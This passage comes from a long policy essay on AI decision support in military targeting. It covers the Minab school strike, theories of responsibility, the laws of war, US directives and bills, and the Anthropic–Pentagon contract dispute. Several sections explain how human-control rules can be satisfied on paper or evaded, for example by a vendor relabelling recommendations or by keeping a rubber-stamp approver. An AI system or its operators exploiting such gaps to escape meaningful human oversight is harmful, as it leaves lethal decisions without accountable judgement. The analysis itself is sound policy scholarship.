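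A later article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), gives AI a larger role. It relays a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review and listed four causes: overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. The headline overstates these findings, since the Pentagon had published no conclusion and AI was only one of the causes listed.

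These accounts are partly compatible. People could have put the school on the list years before anyone used Maven, and the military could still have relied on software to prepare strikes so quickly that nobody rechecked the list. Albergotti's sources mostly address how the error got into the data. Overreliance on AI would help explain why it stayed there until the military launched the missile. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the investigation and spoke six months later, which is some reason to give them more weight, but they were also anonymous, and nobody outside the Pentagon can read the findings they described.

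The official inquiry has added little to the public record. An initial review found American forces likely responsible, and in March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered a formal investigation. Reuters (2026) describes it as an administrative inquiry that usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the findings in April. In June, President Trump said it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026). As of July, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings (AP, 2026), and in September the Bloomberg investigation described the review as unreleased.

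The military also did not complete its usual assessment of the strike. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that analysts finished the first two stages within a week and confirmed that the United States had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence. One American official said that the independent investigation replaced this stage and was taking long because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources said that the two could have run at the same time. They added that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran avoid a similar mistake.

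### What an approver could have known

The reports point to five pieces of information that bore on the strike, and they were in different places.

| Information | Where it was | Who had it before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The building was coded as a military target | The official target database | Central Command |
| Intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date | Warnings in the databases | Senior commanders, according to CNN's sources |
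| An analyst had noticed changes in 2019 | A tool with no link to the target database | An analyst, but not the commanders |
| A fence separated the building from the base | Satellite images from about 2016 | Anyone who compared them with older ones |
| There was a school on the site | Business listings and other public web pages | Anyone who searched |

An officer who saw only the target file had little reason to object. The file labeled a building beside a real naval base as military, and the old images were consistent with that label. More time with the same file would not have helped much, because the person who knew most about the building had recorded that knowledge where the approver would never see it. The grant official who has only a score and a two-sentence summary is in the same position, except that the official can ask for the application.

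The warnings put senior commanders in a different position. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages about the state of the intelligence. CNN's sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings did not identify the building as a school, but they were a reason to look again, and someone who did could have found out that it was one.

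How useful the warnings were depends partly on how many targets had one, and none of the reports gives that number. Commanders could easily have set aside ten targets in a thousand, but if half the list had warnings, the school would not have stood out, and heeding every warning would have delayed hundreds of strikes. A commander might also have feared losing surprise, because people and equipment can leave a base once a war starts, although the building itself had been in the database for years and would have stayed where it was.

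The missing check would also have been quick. If finding a site on a public map and looking for schools or hospitals took five minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, or about a day's work for ten or eleven people. Even the lone reviewer with 86 seconds might have had time for a quick search, though not to read the rest of the file. There seems to have been no procedure that required anyone to search.

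American military doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before attacking Iran, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

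On this evidence, much of the effective decision was made before the war, when the building was recorded in the database as a military site and stayed there after it became a school. The commanders could have changed the outcome but, if CNN's sources are right, prioritized speed. Maven's share of the decision is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether American forces would still have struck the school that day if Maven had ranked it lower or left it out. An investigator would need Maven's logs and a record of what the officers saw to answer that. If the building was already on an approved list, removing the software might have changed only the date of the strike.

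### Whether human approval and AI protect civilians

In defending its use of AI recommendations, the military first points out that people remain in charge. Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike each target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Albergotti found no sign that the armed forces or Palantir wanted to remove humans from the process entirely. But Palantir expects language models to do more of the planning and perhaps, one day, to make targeting decisions autonomously.

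Defenders also argue that better software could save civilians. Blanchard and Bruun cite proposals to use AI to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. After Minab, some targeting experts suggested that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. That check would probably have found the school. The task suits software because it is dull, the list of targets is long and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

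The military already had computer vision software that, according to Albergotti's sources, can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and find changes such as new walls. But the military usually ran it only after a human reviewer had noticed something odd. The reviewers of the Minab site had outdated information that gave them little reason to suspect anything, so they may never have asked for the comparison. Running the software automatically on every fixed target would remove the dependence on a reviewer's suspicion.

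A map comparison would produce more alerts, but commanders might bypass them. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, senior commanders had alerts and went ahead anyway. The check would protect civilians more reliably if an alert automatically removed the target from the list until someone had resolved the alert. The strike would then be delayed by default, and a commander who wanted to go ahead would have to override the removal and leave a record.

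Critics doubt that human approval means much when the people giving it can't check the target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Minab case supports this argument only in part. It shows that a target can pass several human reviews with a serious error in its file, but the error was there long before any AI sped up the process.

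The criticism of the precautions has more direct support. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions. The public listings make this hard to dispute, since journalists could search them after the strike and an army surely could have done so beforehand.

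Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the founding director of Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a dying career field after the military had spent two decades concentrating on counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people to fill such jobs in 2017. Shanahan still supports combining people and machines, but he has warned about "short-circuiting critical human review". If an army automates the production of targets while losing the people who know how to check them, less human judgement will go into each approval, even if the rules stay the same.

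The United States has collected little evidence to test the claim that AI reduces civilian harm. In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). That number is a poor measure of how often strikes killed civilians, because it depends on how many cases anyone investigates. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and an official told The Intercept that this person had not finished the cases from Yemen and had hundreds more waiting from Iran. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about its use of AI for targeting and its protections for civilians.

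## Who is responsible when a human approves what a system proposed

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if they helped cause it and knew enough about what they were doing. Someone who approves a software recommendation can fail to meet either condition, even with full authority to reject it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, holds that a person is morally responsible only if they were able to weigh the options and decide. It also separates causing harm from being to blame for it. In its example, a scientist stumbles when a fly gets in her eye and breaks a tube of poison, killing her colleagues. She caused their deaths, but she would be morally responsible for them if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Ignorance excuses people only when they had no duty to find out, so a driver who runs a red light isn't excused by not knowing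 what red means.

### The grain store

Suppose a captain on a night shift can approve or refuse strikes. Software proposes striking a building that it classifies as an ammunition store with 90% confidence, because trucks load there after dark. The captain reads the file, checks a recent satellite image, finds nothing that contradicts the classification and approves the strike. The building is a grain store with several families asleep inside. The trucks load after dark because farmers move grain at night during the harvest to avoid the heat.

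The software's engineers had never tested it during a harvest, and they said so on page 140 of the manual. The army's training course left that page out. The commander who chose the software believed it was right nine times in ten wherever it was used.

The captain helped cause the deaths, because the strike would not have happened if she had refused. Her causal role would be less clear if every refusal went to a second officer who approved everything. Her approval would still be part of how the strike came about, but the deaths would have happened even if she had refused.

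The bigger problem is that she did not know the software was mistaking a harvest for arms traffic. Nothing in the file showed it, and she had no particular reason to ask about farming. The software cannot answer for the mistake either. Most governments agree that machines cannot bear responsibility, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*.

### The responsibility gap

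Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. With an ordinary machine, an operator who knows from the manual what it will do is responsible for the results of using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

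Machines that learn upset this division. The programmer writes a learning procedure, and the resulting rules are spread across numerical weights that nobody can read directly. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on experience the maker never saw, and learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor, and he misses the start of a meeting. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either.

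In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers having a person check each output and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and would be unnecessary if an expert were there to check it. He adds that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them.

Armies and public agencies have since adopted the arrangement he dismissed. The captain is there to check what the software proposes, but it has compared thousands of truck movements and she has seen one file, so she can't check it as a real expert could.

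The rest of the case supports Matthias less well. The engineers could not have predicted how the software would classify this building, but they knew they had not tested it at harvest. Someone can foresee a kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular one. An army can also turn off the software's learning before deployment and test that exact version, and then the part of Matthias's argument that depends on learning in use would not apply.

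### Denying the gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that losing control of a machine does not remove responsibility for it. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She could not steer during the seizure, but she had known the risk, weighed it and chosen to drive. Similarly, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon knows that it may kill civilians, though not when or where. In another of the chapter's examples, a soldier fires because a faulty drone has identified the wrong man. He is less responsible than if he had relied on his own eyes and a pistol, but still responsible to some degree. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also rejects the idea that technology creates a gap in responsibility.

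The epileptic driver resembles the commander more than the captain. The commander chose the software, could have asked where it had been tested, and could have decided not to use it on the shift. The captain arrived to find it already running, and unless she was free to work without it, she did not choose the risk as the driver did.

Almost any weapon may foreseeably kill civilians, so foreseeing those deaths doesn't show that the commander did anything wrong. The chapter allows for this by treating a responsible person as someone who can properly be considered for blame or punishment but may deserve neither. It also accepts that there can be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The grain store would come close to this if the engineers had run every reasonable test and the harvest had still surprised them.

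The chapter distinguishes a true gap in responsibility from the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design faults. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out each person's share. The grain store case mostly has the same problem. The engineers buried a warning, the course designers left it out, and the commander did not ask.

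Even a true responsibility gap might not matter much. The chapter argues that a programmer can often prevent a repeat without anyone being punished, and that a funeral can affirm the worth of the dead. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps as an advantage of autonomous machines. An approver gets little of that advantage. The army could relieve the captain of a terrible choice only by openly handing it to the machine, but here her name is on the approval.

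### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct gauge of the reactor's water level, and the tank operators used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

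The operators did make mistakes, as did the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that aircraft.

Elish points to American certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. A vendor of decision-support software can get a similar result by stating in the contract that the user makes the final decision.

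Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the public mostly blamed the software. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months studying the causes by the time the accidents became widely known. The captain also had no warning, which would count in her favour. But a strike on sleeping families would be news the next morning, when the easiest fact to establish would be that she had approved it.

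Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often the pattern occurs. After the Minab strike, reporters mostly wrote about an outdated database and senior commanders, perhaps because outsiders don't know who approved the strike.

The concept is a warning that the captain may get more than her share of the blame, but it also gives no way to work out what her share is. She may not even feel that the choice was hers, since participants in the drone experiment felt less responsible when the software left them only one action.

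### Tracking and tracing

Both problems concern what happens after an accident. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead ask what has to be in place beforehand. Meaningful human control means enough human involvement that the outcome reflects human judgement and a person can answer for it. They argue that having a human present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

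Tracking requires the system to respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. Correct answers don't prove that it does, because its answers must also change when those facts change. For example, image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was really detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The captain's software had the same fault, because it responded to trucks at night when she cared about whether the building held weapons.

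Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Almost exactly this happened at the grain store, where nobody had both the engineers' knowledge and the commander's responsibility.

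Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is responsible for having decided to drink. Operators likewise have a duty to check that a system will let them do their job properly before they rely on it, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the captain had been offered the full manual and an afternoon to study it, part of the responsibility would trace to her. On the facts given, responsibility traces to the people who shortened the course and the commander who relied on it.

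The weakness of the tracing condition is that one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. If one engineer had understood the software's limits and felt answerable for the strikes, the condition would be met even though the captain did neither. Someone who is merely in a position to understand also satisfies it, so an army might claim to comply because it had offered a course.

### What the laws of war require

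Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but similar duties exist in customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time. The law judges the decision by the information reasonably available then, so a mistake can be lawful if the belief behind it was honest and reasonable. The captain may well pass this test because she read the file, looked at a recent image and had no reason to suspect a harvest. If she had approved the target without opening the file, her belief might have been just as honest, but it would hardly have been reasonable.

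The commander is in a weaker position, because planning an attack includes choosing how to find targets, and the commander could feasibly have asked the engineers what they had not tested. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo similarly argues that if a targeting platform used outdated data, the failure to configure it to use recent data would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

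The law is less clear about how far an officer may trust software that is usually right. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilities weakens duties that depend on the facts of each attack. Even if the software has been right about 90% of buildings, the captain's duty depends on the facts about the particular building in question.

### Why a wrongful strike may not be a crime

Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires the attacker to have wilfully directed the attack at them. Some courts take "wilfully" to include recklessness, where the attacker knew of the risk and accepted it. The captain meant to destroy ammunition. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact rules out guilt if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Her reliance on the software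 is evidence of such a mistake, and that evidence is stronger if the software has a better track record.

A gross failure to verify a target can help to prove a crime because, Bo writes, it can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that those responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. That inference is stronger against commanders who had received warnings than against an approver who saw only the target file.

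Approving many targets makes it harder to establish what the captain knew. Suppose she approves 60 in a shift, and the software is right 90% of the time. She can honestly believe that each target is probably military. Yet on average six will be wrong, and if the errors are unrelated, the chance that all 60 are right is about 0.2%. A criminal court would normally examine one attack at a time, and near-certainty that some target was wrong doesn't show that she knew a particular one was. The figures are better evidence against whoever set the pace, because that person made a decision about all 60.

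Command responsibility does not cover the commander here, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The captain committed no crime because she acted in good faith, and software can't commit one, so the commander is not liable on this basis even if he should have known about the harvest problem.

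A commander could still be guilty through his own conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They regard the resulting attack as deliberate and the commander as culpable.

The state's responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, if they break the rules, must pay compensation where the case demands it. If the army failed to take a feasible precaution, the state has broken the law even if no court could convict anyone. States must also prevent and suppress violations. According to a post published by the ICRC (2023), policy discussions on autonomous weapons had examined this duty only superficially.

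State responsibility also has a limit. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the mistake was reasonable, the state has not breached its duty to verify the target, and the victims' families may have no claim to compensation.

### Ways of assigning responsibility

A rule that names one accountable officer ensures that someone is held responsible, but not necessarily the right person. American aviation law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Elish notes that this rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over much of the control. If an army names the captain, it has only chosen whom to blame. Naming the commander is better, provided that he receives the software's test results and can suspend its use, because he then has the knowledge and the influence over the outcome that responsibility requires.

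Duties on developers can supply the missing knowledge, depending on what the duties require. If developers only have to disclose the software's limits, the engineers can point to page 140. On Matthias's account of manuals, that disclosure would even help to move responsibility to the operator. A stricter duty would require developers to test the software for each new region and season, and to display a warning on the captain's screen whenever the software is used outside the tested conditions.

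States party to Additional Protocol I must already review the legality of new weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun say it is unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support software. Reviewing such software would give the army an occasion to ask what the developer had not tested.

Mandatory records help with the ferry problem of dividing responsibility among many people, though they don't make anyone responsible. A log that shows only the captain's name and the time of her approval makes it easier to blame her. Investigators would reach a fairer result if they could also see what was on her screen, the test results, the commander's instructions about pace and the name of whoever cut page 140 from the course. With enough such cases, they could calculate something like the ResQu score to see how much approvers contributed.

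Making the organisation liable works well when many people each made a small mistake, because the victims don't have to prove whose mistake was decisive. It also gives the organisation a reason to fix the software and the training course. But it doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame, and an army with a large budget might pay the damages and carry on as before.

If liability depends on fault, it also doesn't apply when the engineers tested everything they reasonably could and still did not foresee the harvest. The families would then get compensation only if the state had agreed to pay for mistaken strikes regardless of fault, and there would still be nobody to blame.

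## Rules that reserve decisions for humans

Courts assign liability after a harm, but governments also try to settle in advance who decides, by promising or ordering that a human will make certain military decisions. Many of these rules are use-based prohibitions, which forbid a use of an AI model but not possession of it. How much each rule forbids depends on a few words, which vary from rule to rule.

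### What American and Chinese leaders agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the "need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement did not define "control", though a person who approves whatever they are given hardly has it. It covers only the decision to launch, not software that detects an incoming missile, estimates how many are coming or drafts possible responses.

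Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes more than one version of that outcome from the interview. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's term for AI. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

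A strike on one building during a war is a military decision but not the launch of a major operation, so under the narrower version, a president who ordered a war would satisfy the agreement for every strike that followed. "Involved" is also much weaker than "control". The Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was a man would count as involved. Bessent's first version, taken literally, has the AI making the decisions with a human somewhere in the process.

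Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which restores the stronger word, "control", but applies it to AI in general. Since 2024, the subject has widened from nuclear launches to military decisions of every kind, and at least in Bessent's account, humans are now to be involved rather than in control. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to a particular version.

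### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy in weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that allow the people in charge of them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force.

The word "appropriate" sets no minimum amount of human judgement. "Allow" is a design requirement, so a weapon can meet it if an operator could exercise judgement, even if none does. The judgement must also concern the use of force, but it need not cover each target. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of object to attack has arguably judged the use of force before the weapon finds a target.

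The directive requires testing and approvals but does not ban any weapon. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities when the 2023 version came out, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases or ships from incoming attacks.

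The list of exclusions matters most for decision support. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which excludes a program that only nominates targets. Oddly, this means it covers a semi-autonomous weapon that can find potential targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, but not a separate program that does the same work on a much larger scale, such as ranking a thousand buildings for a headquarters.

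### Proposals to extend it

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame this gap on the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because it influences the use of force without carrying it out. They argue that the software shapes the choice before a human gets involved, as a shortlist does. They want the directive to require that one named person be accountable for each engagement that uses AI-generated targets, that operators review each target carefully at every stage, and that logs of the system's reasoning be kept. They also want lawyers to review the software as a means or method of warfare.

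*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a different extension of the directive. It would count any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, including software that commands other weapons. That would close a loophole, because an army could otherwise automate the command software and claim that each drone was only carrying out commands. But software that advises an officer and waits for approval would still fall outside the definition, however little the officer contributed.

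On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update must respect the chain of command, but the memorandum doesn't specify whether the directive should cover decision support.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the phrase includes systems for planning operations, developing targets and matching weapons to them. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The draft would bring Maven within the Pentagon's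 rules on autonomy, but it would not forbid anything, and the Pentagon would write the guidelines itself.

The Senate committee's draft is more specific about what systems must do. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, its main requirements are that humans can supervise and stop a system, that manual control remains possible if something fails, and that the system records the data and logic behind target selection. The draft also requires the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "exercise" appropriate levels of judgement. This small change from the directive's "allow" makes the rule cover what people do as well as what the design permits.

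Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, added a provision to this draft that would write the 2023 directive into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the provision, if it survived, would effectively override the president's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from the process. However, an officer could be held responsible for a strike without having made the decision, and would then be only a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for what the system decided.

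The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's lack of transparency over the war with Iran. The House committee released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House phrase and Kelly's provision come from the committee drafts of June, so their wording is evidence of how lawmakers tried to separate advice from decisions, not of what the law requires.

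Two other Senate bills went further. One, Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, regardless of how much AI contributed. Its requirements apply to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", but only if the system is also an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could therefore argue that stand-alone software such as Maven is exempt.

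Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* avoids that problem by regulating uses of AI. AI could recommend targets but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". A senior official would have to approve each high-consequence application, including recommending targets for lethal operations, before forces could use it. The accountable person would need training, the practical ability to override the system, and the information needed to understand its recommendations "to the extent technically feasible". The last condition could become a large exception, because the harder a model's recommendations are to explain, the less explanation the bill would require.

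### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor can also write limits into its contract. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

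President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and a supporter of military AI, questioned whether careful analysis or politics was driving such decisions, Common Dreams reports.

The White House's June memorandum calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for keeping the system's use lawful. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their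 products. The memorandum's text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct.

The government is reasonably concerned about relying on a company that could withdraw a system during a war. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president, and the company's limits might change with its management. But a developer often knows more than the buyer about where a model fails, as did the engineers who had never tested their software during a harvest. A buyer is less likely to overlook a refusal to sell the model for that purpose than a warning deep in its documentation.

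"Any lawful use" would also permit a fully autonomous weapon that passed its reviews and complied with the laws of war, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban any autonomous weapon. Anthropic's contractual limit was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

But a limit on fully autonomous weapons would have made little difference to decision support, because officers still approved the targets that Maven helped prepare. Claude was reportedly in use inside Maven on the first day of the war with Iran, while the dispute was under way. If it suggested targets, as reported, it could have done so without breaching the limit.

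### An attack warning at 97%

Suppose an early-warning system takes in data from satellites and other sensors and filters out most of it as noise. It reports a nuclear attack with 97% confidence and shows the country's leader three responses, each with a list of targets. The leader has a few minutes to decide, picks the middle option and gives the order.

| Rule or proposal | How it applies |
|---|---|
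| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Apparently satisfied, because a human gave the order |
| Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it | Satisfied, because a human was involved |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Doesn't apply, because warning software is not a weapon |
| Senate committee's draft | Probably satisfied, because it bans AI for the launch decision but not for nuclear targeting |
| House committee's draft | The system would come under guidelines that the Pentagon has yet to write |
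| Gillibrand's bill | Breached if AI chose the targets in the three options, but not by the warning itself |

Only Gillibrand's bill would forbid any part of this. The Senate draft could forbid more if using AI "for" a decision includes using it to inform one. But under that reading, the draft would ban AI from early warning altogether, which would be odd because it doesn't mention early warning.

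The leader still has to exercise some judgement, beginning with what 97% means. It might mean that 97 out of 100 such warnings are real, or that the software detects 97% of real attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless events. In the second case, if one suspicious event in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 events include 100 attacks. The software would flag 97 of those attacks and 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless events, so only about 3% of its warnings would be real.

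A leader with a few minutes to decide is unlikely to ask which meaning applies, and the engineers may be unable to say. No country has been attacked with nuclear missiles, so developers must test the software on simulations and on launches that were not attacks.

Even a leader who trusts the figure has to weigh two possible mistakes. Suppose launching in response to a false alarm is *M* times as bad as failing to respond in time to a real attack. If *p* is the chance that the attack is real, launching carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*M* and waiting a loss of *p*. Launching is better only when

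*p* > *M*/(*M* + 1).

If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91% and the leader should launch at 97%. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold is 98% and the leader should wait. The software can't supply *M*, so this part of the decision belongs to the leader. But whoever designed the screen may already have assumed a value for it. None of the three responses on the screen is "wait for more evidence", and a frightened person with a few minutes to decide may not think of waiting.

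The leader is in a worse position than the mayor facing a hurricane, who could ask another forecaster. One system has filtered the evidence, interpreted it and drafted the options. If it has misclassified something harmless as a missile, all three options are based on that error, and the leader can't correct it by choosing among them.

### Three ways to write a prohibition

A rule can reserve a decision for humans by specifying who performs the final act, how much influence AI may have, or what procedure people must follow.

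| | Final act | Influence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | A human must authorise the attack | No AI may support, recommend or materially influence the decision | Humans need independent evidence, time, real alternatives and a record |
| **Clarity** | High | Low for "materially influence" | High if the rule gives figures |
| **Evasion** | Easy | Depends on the verb | Possible, but takes more work |
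| **Military cost** | Usually low | Very high | Moderate, but high when minutes count |
| **Verifiability** | Good for the approval, poor for its substance | Poor | Good for inspectors with access to files |

A final-act rule has the advantage that everyone knows what it requires. It also clearly forbids something important, a system that automatically launches missiles after detecting an attack. Its drawbacks are usually small, but they grow when an attack arrives too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Even Gillibrand's bill, which would ban most autonomous weapons, makes exceptions for supervised systems that defend bases and ships against such attacks.

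A signature is enough to satisfy such a rule, which is its weakness. The leader in the early-warning case complies by picking any of the three options, and so does the officer who approves every target in the queue. A country could automate its decisions and still comply by keeping one person at the end of the process, without giving that person any information or time to decide.

An influence rule addresses that weakness but is hard to write, as the House committee's phrase shows. The committee used the phrase to decide which systems need guidelines, and its breadth does little harm there. A ban with the same wording would cover weather forecasts, translations and maps produced with AI, because they all count as "support". An army that obeyed the ban would have to remove AI from almost everything its commanders read.

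"Recommend" is narrower but easier to evade. A vendor can delete the word "recommended", put the same target at the top of the list and call the output a description. "Materially influence" would cover that case, but someone would have to prove the influence, which is the problem Colorado had with its civilian law. "Intended to" leaves another gap, because a general-purpose language model that an army bought for office work was not intended to influence strikes, even if an officer asks it to compare two targets.

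An influence ban would create a severe military disadvantage. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that one small drone may need three to six people to operate. Bondar and Mande argue that humans can't process the volume of data without software. They add that waiting is also risky because Russia is already using fully autonomous drones and learning from them. Their figures support using more software to coordinate drones. They are weaker evidence that software must also choose the targets, and they don't show that a nuclear decision needs AI recommendations.

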